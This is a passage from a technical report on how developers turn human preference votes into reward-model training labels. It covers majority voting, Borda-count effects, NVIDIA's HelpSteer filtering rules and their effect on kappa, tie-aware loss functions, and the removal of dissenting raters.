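Applying these findings to preference labels requires extrapolation. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studies the line between hateful and merely offensive posts, suggests that reward models will also be overconfident where values conflict. It presents this as a hypothesis because its evidence comes from one dataset and one model family. It also acknowledges that the dissenter in a two-to-one split may simply have misread the post.

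### How a reward model combines people

Developers who skip the majority vote and train on every vote still combine the raters' preferences, because the reward model gives each answer one score for everybody. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when votes depend on "hidden context", Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others. Hidden context is anything that affects the votes but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions.

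The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the model can give any answer any score. It also adds a small penalty on large scores, because the loss might otherwise have no minimum.

The Borda winner is the majority winner when there are only two answers, but with three it can be the majority's second choice. Suppose the necklace request has a long, a medium and a short answer. Sixty percent of users rank them long, medium, short, and the other 40% rank them medium, short, long. The table shows how much each group values each answer, using invented numbers.

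| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Medium | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 70% |
| Short | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 20% |

The long answer has by far the highest average value, and it beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But the medium answer has the highest Borda count, because everyone prefers it to the short one. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes gives scores of about 1.55 for the medium answer, 1.24 for the long one and 0 for the short one. The model predicts that the long answer will beat the medium one 42% of the time, but 60% of people prefer the long one.

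Majority voting before training can change the result again. With three-rater majorities, the medium answer still has the higher Borda count, winning 67.6% of its comparisons to the long answer's 64.8%. With five-rater majorities, the long answer leads 68.3% to 65.9%. So a developer who paid for two more votes per pair would train the language model to prefer a different answer, though no user's preferences had changed. The long answer would also have won from the start if the developer had never sampled the short one.

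The votes alone cannot show whether the medium answer is a bad result. If its value to the 60% were 9 instead of 1, its average value would be 6.6, higher than the long answer's 6, but everyone's ranking would be the same, and so would every vote. This illustrates another of the paper's theorems, that no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone, however many votes it has, because a vote does not record how much the voter cares. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) similarly finds that training one model on the average reward across types of user requires additional information about the raters.

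Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them vote against answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Leaving the grant out saves the majority a moment's reading, but a poorer student could miss the chance to go to college as a result. The researchers do not conclude that intense preferences should always win, and they warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

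Borda count also gives raters a reason to vote insincerely. In the necklace example, the 60% could make their favourite win by pretending to prefer the short answer to the medium one, which would cut the medium answer's share of wins to 40%.

The paper tests the theorem on simulated votes. Some options had the same value to everyone, and others had a high value to half the population and none to the rest. An option worth 0.79 to everyone has a higher Borda count than one worth 1.8 to half and nothing to the rest, although the second has the higher average, 0.9. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average.

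Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of the mixture on real data. The AI company Anthropic had raters compare some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and published both sets together. The researchers gave reward models trained on this data a safe answer and a harmful one to prompts designed to trick chatbots. The model trained only on harmlessness votes scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts, the one trained only on helpfulness votes for 52.4%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%. Because the raters had different instructions, the experiment shows the effect of merging two standards of judgment. Differences in taste may have smaller effects.

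### Reward gaps on agreed and disputed pairs

If reward models learned how annotators split on each pair, they would give disputed pairs smaller reward gaps than agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training separate reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, all based on Llama 3 8B. Some models learned from one combined label per pair, and others learned from every vote as a separate example. The researchers then measured the reward gaps on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

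Besides Bradley-Terry models, they trained regression models on HelpSteer2. These models predict the score from 1 to 5 that raters give an answer, and training reduces the squared error. The regression model trained on combined scores produced these average gaps between the two answers:

| Type of pair | Average gap |
|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Most raters saw a tie | 0.86 |
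| Raters disagreed about which was better | 1.22 |
| Raters had strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

The gap in scores shrank by 22% on disputed pairs but was still much larger than on ties, and it was even larger where the opposing preferences were strong. Training a language model with these scores would reward it for choosing one side nearly as much as if the raters had agreed.

Training on every vote made the Bradley-Terry models less confident in general. In MultiPref, the average probability the model gave to the answer it scored higher, which cannot be below 0.5, fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. The changes were smaller in HelpSteer2, from 0.75 to 0.72 on agreed pairs and from 0.67 to 0.63 on ties.

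A model that is less confident about every pair does not help a developer find the disputed ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how well a small gap identified pairs with strong preferences on both sides. They used AUROC, the chance that a random pair of this kind has a smaller gap than a random pair of the other kind, so guessing gives 0.5. Bradley-Terry models trained on combined labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, while those trained on every vote scored 0.438 and 0.489. Two much larger public reward models, from Skywork and NVIDIA, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

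Training on all votes therefore did not solve the problem. The evidence that it made the problem worse on MultiPref is weak. Only about 11% of MultiPref pairs have strong preferences on both sides. The test set probably contained around 55 such pairs, so a difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

Using all the votes did not help, although the 0.41 gap suggests that it should. The calculation behind that gap assumes the model can recognise pairs with a 60–40 split, but in practice it has to predict from the text of two new answers how people would divide. A model that has learned to favour detail will give a long answer a similar lead in score whether the request is for gift advice or for a full explanation of a tax form. The models also predicted individual raters' votes poorly, matching only 65% to 68% of them. However, reward models that predicted a range of scores for each answer,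 instead of a single score, identified disputed pairs better than chance, so some of the information could be learned.

Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed this, because the Bradley-Terry models agreed with raters about equally often whichever labels they were trained on. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) reports a similar problem in judgments of cyberbullying severity, where two models can match the majority label equally often but differ greatly in how well they match the spread of the votes.

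### When several answers are acceptable

A comparison also doesn't show whether the losing answer was good enough. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua and colleagues, June 2026), a Malaysian study, tested this by having its 20 participants accept or reject each answer on its own, with three people judging each request. For 79% of the 107 requests, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority, though chance alone would give about the same figure.

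One request was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A rule that keeps only the most accepted answer discards the second, even though most participants accepted it.

Under that rule, the first answer shown won 57 requests, the second 36 and the third 14. But a majority accepted each about equally often, on 79, 80 and 73 requests. Chua and colleagues conclude that choosing a single winner distorts the picture of what people support. Some of the distortion probably comes from how they broke ties, since 44 of the 107 requests had no single most accepted answer. The second answer received more acceptances overall than the first, 220 against 212.

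The result is also only slightly above chance on a stricter test than the 79%. All three people accepted at least two of the answers for 21.5% of the requests, compared with about 18% if they had rated independently at the same overall rate. The instructions may also have encouraged generosity, since participants were told that there was no single correct answer and that they could accept all three answers.

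People can accept two answers and still prefer one, so a majority label that ranks the pragmatic advice first could be accurate. But during training, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores grows, even though people were happy with both. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so they cannot show how much this affects a chatbot's answers.

### When a majority label works

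The calculation that erased the 40% can also justify majority voting. Suppose A is factually correct, B is wrong, and each rater independently chooses correctly 60% of the time. A majority of three raters is then correct 64.8% of the time, a majority of five 68.3% of the time, and a majority of a very large panel almost always. If each rater is right 80% of the time, three raters produce the correct label 89.6% of the time and five do so 94.2% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published this result, known as the jury theorem, in 1785. Votes for B are mistakes in this case, so the developer is right to remove them.

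The theorem assumes that raters are right more often than not and that their mistakes are independent. If each rater has only a 40% chance of noticing a plausible false claim, a three-person majority will catch it 35.2% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that chance further. Raters who share a background or rely on the same rule of thumb, such as trusting longer answers, tend to make the same mistakes, so five votes may be little more informative than one. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* points out that the choice of voting rule depends on assumptions about the noise in people's reports.

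Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly defend training on pooled votes. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. Ordinary lapses of attention may roughly meet this condition, but disagreement over length does not, because it raises the long answer's value for some people and lowers it for others.

Majority labels can also be good enough for comparing whole models. *Whose Gold?* computed separate majority labels for the crowd workers and the experts who judged the same MultiPref pairs. The two sets of labels differed substantially on individual pairs but produced the same ranking of the six language models. Errors and differences of taste on individual pairs can cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But the same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models with probability 0.86, so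 this agreement between rankings may depend on having only a few models.

Even when nobody is mistaken, there is a good argument for choosing the majority's answer to a single question, because it satisfies the most people when a chatbot knows nothing about the user. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, always answering A satisfies 60%. Giving A to a random 60% of users and B to the rest would satisfy only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

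This argument assumes that raters resemble the users and that users on either side lose about as much when they get the wrong answer, which was not true of the students who needed the Pell Grant. It is strongest for isolated questions, where different people lose each time. But preferences for length and layout tend to carry over from one request to the next. If the same 40% of users want short answers to most of their questions, a model that follows the majority will disappoint them nearly every time, and it could often do better by asking how much detail they want.

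## Discarding ties and low-agreement pairs

A majority vote keeps every preference pair, however close the vote was, but many developers discard pairs on which raters split or saw no difference. NVIDIA discarded about 30% of its HelpSteer2-Preference pairs this way and reported far higher agreement among the remaining votes. Removing low-agreement pairs automatically raises average agreement, so most of that rise would have appeared even if the raters had voted at random.

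### What developers mean by a tie

The word "tie" covers three situations. In a declared tie, a rater marks both answers as equally good. In a forced choice, a rater who finds the answers equally good has to pick one. In an averaged zero, raters favour different answers and their votes cancel out.

Suppose three people think the long and the short necklace answers are equally good. On a form with a tie option, they would all mark a tie. On NVIDIA's forced-choice form, each of them must vote −1 or 1. If they pick at random, all three will choose the same answer a quarter of the time, and the pair will get a unanimous winner that nobody preferred. Otherwise they split two to one and the average rounds to zero, as it would if they had mild but real preferences that conflicted.

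Declared ties are a poor indicator of differences in taste. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 Arena requests. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest requests and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, probably because almost any model can answer an easy question and two correct answers to a factual question look alike. Users were more likely than usual to pick a winner on the most subjective requests. Ties are also more common between closely matched models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of Arena models, and 21.1% where the two models were nearly equal.

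A declared tie can also mean that both answers are bad. The raters for *Aya Model* (2024), a multilingual language model, could choose "Both good" or "Both bad", though their instructions told them to use ties sparingly. The form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) separates "Tie" from "Both bad / cannot judge" and tells annotators that they need not force a preference. Annotators may consider length and formatting only when the answers are otherwise equal.

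There is a respectable argument for forced choice besides NVIDIA's wish to make raters look harder. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) calls the "no preference" option controversial and tests it by simulation. The simulated observers declared no preference whenever they could not notice a difference, and the analysis split each such vote equally between the two options. This narrowed the confidence intervals but made differences look smaller than they were. An observer who has to guess will still lean slightly towards the better option, and that lean becomes measurable over many votes.

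However, preference datasets rarely have many votes per pair. If a faint difference leads people to choose the better answer 55% of the time, the majority of three raters will choose it only 57.5% of the time. Forcing them to choose between such similar answers therefore produces the wrong label 42.5% of the time.

### The HelpSteer rules in order

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues turned three to five votes into a label as follows:

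1. Raters voted on the six-step scale, which has no zero and on which negative votes favour the first answer. NVIDIA ignored votes that rejected both answers as invalid.
2. NVIDIA kept the three most similar votes on each pair, to stop outliers from interfering.
3. It dropped the pair if those three votes spanned more than two points. This removed 10% of pairs.
4. It averaged the three votes, rounded the result to the nearest whole number and left the pair out of training if the result was zero. This removed 22% of the remaining pairs, taking the total from 9,125 to 7,118.

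In the paper's example, a panel votes −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three votes are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so NVIDIA drops the pair. A panel of five can be just as divided and still pass, for example with votes of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −2. The closest three are 2, 2 and 1, which span one point and average 1.67, so the label is 2, meaning the second answer is "better". The average of all five votes is only 0.2, but the two votes for the first answer have been discarded, and the three that remain all favor the second.

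| Votes | Three votes kept | Span | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | | dropped at step 3 |
| −2, 2, 2 | −2, 2, 2 | 4 | | dropped at step 3 |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −0.33 | rounds to 0, dropped at step 4 |
| −2, −2, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1.67 | second answer "better" |

Wang and colleagues used the same rules for HelpSteer3-Preference but made one stricter, so that a single vote that neither answer is valid removes the whole pair. They explain that a span of more than two points suggests either that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters missed something important. The first explanation describes legitimate disagreement, but the rule treats it the same way as error.

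Far fewer HelpSteer3 pairs averaged to zero. Removing them cut the training set from 38,459 to 36,299, a loss of 5.6%, according to Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. The smaller share does not show that the raters agreed more. The labels for English conversation, science and programming cluster around −2 and 2, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendor may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments. Ratings of −2, −2 and 2 fail the span rule, so that disagreement never appears as a zero.

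### Why the surviving votes always agree

When three votes remain, these rules leave only pairs on which all three favour the same answer. The proof takes a few lines.

Together, the span rule and the last rule drop every pair whose three votes include at least one for each answer. A vote for the first answer is −1 or lower and a vote for the second is 1 or higher, so opposing votes are at least two points apart. The span rule allows no more than two points, and the form has no zero, so a pair with opposing votes passes only if all three votes are −1 or 1. Their average is then −0.33 or 0.33, which rounds to zero, and the last rule drops the pair.

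The reverse also holds. Three votes for the same answer span at most two points, from 1 to 3 or from −3 to −1, and their average can't round to zero. A pair therefore survives exactly when its three kept votes favour the same answer, so the two numerical limits together amount to a test of unanimity.

This test is stricter when there are fewer raters. With three raters, all must agree, and with four, three must agree. With five forced-choice votes, at least three always favour the same answer, so the span rule can never remove the pair. Nearly every five-vote pair therefore survives, with the same outcome as a simple majority vote. The exceptions are panels such as −1, −1, 1, 3 and 3. Here −1, −1 and 1 are as close together as 1, 3 and 3, so what happens to the pair depends on which three votes the program keeps.

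Additional raters can therefore turn a discarded pair into an apparently unanimous one. Votes of −2, 2 and 2 span four points, so the pair is discarded. If two more people vote −2 and 1, the pair passes with the label "better", although opinion is now more evenly divided. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA added two raters where the first three differed widely on helpfulness. If the same people also voted on the pairs, the most disputed requests were the most likely to have five votes and to pass.

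### How the filter raises kappa

The raw HelpSteer2-Preference votes had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest votes and dropping pairs with a large span raised it to 0.843, and dropping the zeros raised it to 0.878. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing outliers effectively improves agreement, and present the final figure as a sign of reliable data.

To see how much of this the filter produces by itself, imagine three raters who never read the answers and choose one of the six options at random. Their raw kappa is 0. Weighted kappa can be written as

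1 − (average squared distance between two votes on the same pair) / (average squared distance expected by chance).

After the filter, the three votes on a pair are all positive or all negative, and each is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 points from zero. Two votes on the same pair then have an average squared distance of 4/3. Over the whole dataset, positive and negative votes are equally common, so the average squared distance expected by chance is 28/3. Kappa is one minus the ratio of these distances, 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86.

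| Votes included | NVIDIA's raters | Raters voting at random |
|---|---|---|
| All votes | 0.489 | 0 |
| After the span rule | 0.843 | 0.83 |
| After dropping zeros | 0.878 | 0.86 |

The NVIDIA raters' raw kappa was well above zero, so they were not voting at random, but their filtered figures barely differ from those random voting would produce. The share of pairs that survive filtering is more informative, since about 70% of NVIDIA's pairs survived, compared with the 25% expected from three random votes per pair. Some of NVIDIA's pairs had four or five votes, however, which made it easier for them to pass the filter.

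Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference and credit it to strict recruitment, quality control, and the removal of outlying votes and disputed pairs. Recruitment may well have helped, but one would need the raw votes to measure how much.

The filter can also mislead researchers who use the released votes. Khorasani and colleagues tested whether strong votes in HelpSteer3-Preference predict how another person will vote. They set aside one vote at a time and, where the other raters on the pair agreed on a winner, checked whether that vote favoured it too. When the other votes had an average strength of 1.5 or less, the vote they set aside agreed 96.35% of the time. When the average was higher, it agreed in all 3,929 cases.

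Khorasani and colleagues take the difference as evidence that strength predicts agreement, though they caution that it does not imply universal agreement in the dataset. But the span rule guarantees the 100%. If two raters vote 2, a third vote of −1 would make the span three points and remove the pair before release. Disagreement can remain only in panels such as 1, 1 and −1.

Their totals match this explanation exactly. About 118 of the 3,236 missing votes in the weaker group disagreed. A unanimous panel contributes three votes to the test, but a panel of 1, 1 and −1 contributes only one, because the remaining two votes agree only when the −1 is set aside. If 118 of the 2,467 pairs were split and the rest unanimous, the test would contain the 7,165 votes that Khorasani and colleagues report. Strong votes may be more reproducible, but this test would have given the same pattern for random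 votes.

### What unanimity does to a 60–40 split

Suppose again that 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, and nobody makes mistakes. A developer asks three random raters about each of many similar pairs and keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. All three choose A with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and all three choose B with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. The developer therefore keeps 28% of the pairs, and A wins 77% of those (21.6 / 28). With five raters instead of three, the developer keeps 8.8% of the pairs, and A wins 88% of them.

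Majority voting without a filter would have given A 64.8% of the labels with three raters and 68.3% with five. Requiring unanimity makes the minority preference disappear much faster, even though each remaining label matches what its raters wanted.

| How people divide | Pairs kept, three raters | Kept labels for A | Pairs kept, five raters | Kept labels for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 25% | 50% | 6% | 50% |
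| 60–40 | 28% | 77% | 9% | 88% |
| 75–25 | 44% | 96% | 24% | 99.6% |
| 90–10 | 73% | 99.9% | 59% | over 99.9% |

A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on single votes tends towards a reward gap of 0.41, the natural logarithm of the odds. Requiring n raters to agree raises the odds to the power n, which multiplies the gap by n, so the gap tends towards 1.22 with unanimous panels of three and 2.03 with unanimous panels of five. HelpSteer pairs with three votes follow the three-rater pattern, while those with five votes stay close to an ordinary majority, for the reasons given above.

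The filter also changes which requests the model learns from. With three raters, a pair on which people split 90 to 10 is 2.6 times as likely to survive as one on which they split 60 to 40. With five raters, it is 6.7 times as likely. The training data therefore shifts toward requests with an obvious winner and away from those where people want different lengths or layouts.

Requiring unanimity would discard most of the human-labelled pairs in MultiPref, where two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair. *Whose Gold?* reports that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, and that only 27.6% of pairs had agreement within both groups. A developer who required all four annotators to agree would keep at most 27.6%, because the two groups might favour different answers.

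### How common filtering is

Published accounts of filtering go back to the early work on RLHF. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect alignment data, quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper. Anthropic included a comparison only if the rater's preference was stronger than the weakest option on the form. It left out ties and weighted the remaining comparisons equally.

Meta's reports show a change from keeping weak preferences to discarding them. For *Llama 2* (2023), raters had to choose an answer even when unsure, then rate it significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta trained its reward models with a margin, a number subtracted from the reward gap in the loss, so that stronger preferences required larger gaps. Pairs with similar answers got a small margin.

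Reward models could learn little from those weak labels. On Meta's helpfulness data, Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the rater's choice 80.7% of the time for "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of the time for "negligibly better/unsure" pairs, which is close to chance. Meta says similar pairs are harder because raters judge them subjectively and rely on subtle details, and argues that accuracy matters most when the answers clearly differ.

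For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), raters again chose from four strengths of preference, with no option for a tie: significantly better, better, slightly better and marginally better. Meta trained both the reward model and the language model only on pairs rated at the two stronger levels and discarded the rest as "similar responses". It also removed the margin term from the reward model's loss, because the term had helped less as the amount of data grew. Unlike NVIDIA's filter, this one depends on how strongly a rater preferred an answer, so it could remove a pair that every rater would judge the same way.

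Developers who create their own comparisons can avoid pairs of nearly equal quality from the start. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites Alibaba's Qwen2 models as an example. A reward model scored several sampled answers, and Alibaba trained on only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

Recent pipelines continue the practice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), raters gave 821 usable judgments, including 148 ties and 382 slight preferences. The final reward model used only the remaining 291, in which the rater called one answer much better. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (May 2026) trains on soft labels but discards pairs with an exact 50–50 split.

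Filtering has also spread to datasets labeled by language models. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, used three model judgments to decide each pair and kept only 3–0 results.

Forms with a tie option are still common for comparing finished models. Raters for Cohere's model *Command A* (2025) could declare a tie, which counted as half a win for each model. Few developers publish their rules, so the share of the industry that filters its training data is unknown. The published examples date from 2022 to 2026 and include Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA.

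### Models that can learn from ties

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives no probability to a tie, but statisticians extended it to do so decades ago. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published one extension in 1967. They reasoned that a judge cannot notice very small differences and will declare a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold, α (alpha). If d is the reward gap between answers A and B, then

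P(A wins) = logistic(d − α),
P(B wins) = logistic(−d − α),
P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins).

With α at 0, ties are impossible and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Chen and colleagues set α to ln 3, about 1.10, so that two equal answers tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. The chance of a tie falls to 42% when the score gap d is 1 and to 11% when it is 3. The loss for a declared tie is lowest when d is 0, so tie labels train the model to score the two answers equally. A label of "A wins" still increases d.

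Chen and colleagues tested this formula, and a similar one that Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It calculates each answer's reward from how much more or less likely the answer has become since training began.

They worked on translation from Chinese and French into English and on summarising Reddit posts. For Chinese, they had a language model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically against a human translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, which gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind.

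Adding the tied pairs made ordinary DPO perform worse, because it had to treat the marginally higher-scoring translation as the winner. The two tie-aware versions did about as well with the tied pairs as ordinary DPO did without them, while changing the original model less.

The larger benefit was in recognising ties. Chen and colleagues used the models' reward gaps to classify new Chinese–English pairs as clear or tied. With the Rao-Kupper formula and the best-performing setting, a model trained only on clear pairs recognised 33.1% of ties, while a tie-aware model trained on both kinds recognised 71.7%. The tie-aware model was less accurate on clear pairs (74.5%, compared with 87.1%) but more accurate overall (73.1%, compared with 60.1%).

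The model trained only on clear pairs also gave tied pairs large gaps in arbitrary directions. The gaps averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with a standard deviation of 1.3 for the tie-aware model. A developer who filters out every close pair may therefore get a model that makes confident predictions about such pairs, because its training data contained none. However, these ties came from automatic scores, and nobody asked people whether they found the translations equal.

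Evidence from pairs that people labelled as ties comes mainly from video generation. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) reports that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model gave many of these pairs sizeable score gaps. A tie-aware version brought those gaps close to zero and kept large gaps for pairs with a clear winner. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same kind of tie-aware loss to train a reward model for faster video generation. For language models, *TODO* (2024) reports that a tie-aware form of DPO consistently beat the ordinary form. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) names the lack of human-labelled data with ties as a limitation of its experiments.

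Wrongly treating pairs as ties can harm a reward model. In *SoliReward* (2025), annotators judged videos one at a time, for example for deformed bodies, so two videos that both failed were not necessarily equally bad. Adding 150,000 such pairs as ties lowered the reward model's accuracy and worsened the human figures in the generated videos. This is a practical reason for annotation forms to separate "both good" from "both bad", or to let raters compare the two failures directly.

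A developer can also use ties without a new formula. With a soft label of 0.5, the slope of the ordinary loss is logistic(d) − 0.5, which pulls the gap d towards zero from either side. *EditReward* (2025), on image editing, observes that images tied overall often have opposite strengths, such as when one follows the instruction better and the other looks better. It turns each suitable tie into two training examples with opposite winners, and reports smoother training and more consistent gains. In an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the two examples together have the same effect as a single example labelled 0.5.

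Whether ties are dropped or labelled 0.5 sometimes makes little difference. *RENEW* (2026) compares the two for models that learn to predict what happens in mazes and puzzles. With a simulated judge, the effect was small and inconsistent. The method drops ties by default to avoid an "uninformative" signal, but a tie is uninformative only if the model already scores the two options equally. If the scores differ, training on a label of 0.5 brings them closer together.

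None of these methods distinguishes indifferent raters from divided ones. If half the raters strongly prefer the long necklace answer and half strongly prefer the short one, equal scores summarize the votes correctly, but the Rao-Kupper formula with α at ln 3 predicts that half the raters will declare a tie, when in fact none would.

### When filtering is sound

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for their filter. When votes are far apart, developers cannot confidently estimate the true preference, and when the average is near zero, the label may add noise to training. Both reasons assume that a true preference exists, which is reasonable for many requests.

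Suppose each pair contains one right and one wrong answer to a sum, and each rater independently picks the right one 80% of the time. A majority vote of three raters labels 89.6% of pairs correctly. Keeping only the pairs on which all three agree raises that to 98.5% but discards 48% of the pairs. A developer with plenty of data might accept that loss.

The grammar study, *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, offers some evidence that filtering removes unreliable labels. Four people judged 50 pairs on which the language models had voted 3–0 and 50 on which they had voted 2–1. When the people reached a consensus, it matched the models' label for 77.4% of the unanimous pairs and 57.9% of the split ones. The samples are small, and leaving out pairs without a human consensus removes the cases most likely to involve legitimate disagreement. Still, labels that match human consensus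 only 58% of the time are a weak basis for training.

The case for discarding slight preferences is weaker. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* justifies it with a repeat test, in which people stood by strong preferences more often than slight ones. But the test covered only 46 strong preferences and 29 slight ones, so the difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, the model could have learned about small differences from the people who stood by their slight preferences.

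Unanimity also does not protect against errors that most raters share. If 60% of raters miss a plausible falsehood and prefer the false answer, 77% of unanimous three-person panels will choose it, just as in the 60–40 split. A developer who takes unanimity as proof of quality would be most confident in these labels.

Filters can remove difficult material along with bad material. When Meta prepared programming examples for Llama 3, it at first kept only those that an earlier Llama model gave full marks for correctness and style. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of challenging requests. Meta then revised some answers to the hardest requests until they passed. These were worked examples, not preference pairs, but disagreement between raters could also be linked to difficulty, since hard requests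 give people more to overlook and weigh.

How ties are handled seems to matter little when comparing whole models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* tries dropping them, splitting them evenly between the two models, and counting them against one of the models. Under all three methods, it finds that the difference between closely matched models is small and takes thousands of votes to detect.

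Filtering is hardest to defend when two good answers differ in length, layout or tone. A split vote then accurately measures what people want, and a larger panel would confirm it. A developer could keep the pair and train on the share of votes for each answer. NVIDIA makes this partly possible for HelpSteer3-Preference by releasing the pairs whose ratings averaged to zero, all of which had only slight preferences on each side. The release excludes pairs that failed the span rule, where raters disagreed most strongly.

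## Removing raters who depart from consensus

Developers remove raters to exclude people who click at random or misunderstand the task, but often identify those people by how much they disagree with someone else. Removing a rater usually discards every vote that person cast, whereas dropping a disputed pair discards only the votes on that pair.

### Three points of removal

An admission test can exclude raters before paid work begins. For InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model tuned with RLHF, OpenAI's researchers ranked sample answers and flagged sensitive text, then gave applicants the same tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers on each task. OpenAI also scored answers that applicants wrote to delicate requests, and asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able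 to judge.

Meta's screening for *Llama 2* was stricter. Applicants had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers in one test, and with its staff's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions in another. An applicant who made no mistakes but differed from the staff on five questions of taste would have failed. For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), NVIDIA's vendor used an English assessment and a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. *HelpSteer2* largely reused this screening.

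Once raters start work, developers can hide check questions among the ordinary ones. Gold questions have a known answer, and attention checks catch people who are not reading. Some developers also check a sample of the finished work themselves. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), the researchers sampled at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. They did not require 100%, partly because that could introduce their own biases. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about harmful answers, used the same 90% threshold. Disagreement in that dataset was especially strong over how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control and marijuana legalisation, on which a careful rater could easily differ from the researchers.

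A developer or vendor can remove the raters who agree least with the others. Wang and colleagues report that, for HelpSteer2, Scale AI removed annotations from raters it considered "untrusted" or who consistently had low agreement with others. Across all stages, NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of all annotations, but that half also includes single outlying votes and the roughly 10% of samples on which raters differed widely.

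Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 at the start to 0.706 after the vendor's checks and 0.791 after the last filter. Removing raters contributed to the first increase, as did clearer guidelines and keeping only the three closest votes. Wang and colleagues tolerated gaps of up to two points on a single answer because they accept that raters can differ in their individual preferences. They describe no similar allowance for a rater whose preferences differ from others' on many answers.

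Anthropic chose raters differently for its helpfulness and harmlessness data. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), it reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who produced about 80% of the data, and judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. It banned a few people for very poor work but did not filter raters by agreement. Anthropic hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller dataset that was checked more heavily. Its researchers later found that they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, and described this agreement as poor.

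*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) connects such choices to different views of what raters are for. If raters are meant to apply the developer's judgment to more answers than its staff could read, it makes sense to select raters who agree with the staff. If their votes are meant to be evidence about which answers are good, as Anthropic appears to have assumed, according to the paper, a developer that selects raters for agreement is choosing evidence to fit its existing view.

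Recent projects still remove data at this stage. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. It could not have filtered by consensus, because each participant judged answers to their own requests. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that filters based on people's votes remain common elsewhere. It is hard to say how common they are, because *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how papers reported their annotation between 2018 and 2025, groups attention checks, repeat questions and the removal of "bad annotators" under a single yes-or-no heading.

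### How agreement becomes a reliability score

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) names agreement with other raters and agreement with experts as two standard criteria for screening raters. The simplest score for agreement with other raters is the percentage of pairs on which a rater matches the majority. Another is the rater's average kappa with the other raters.

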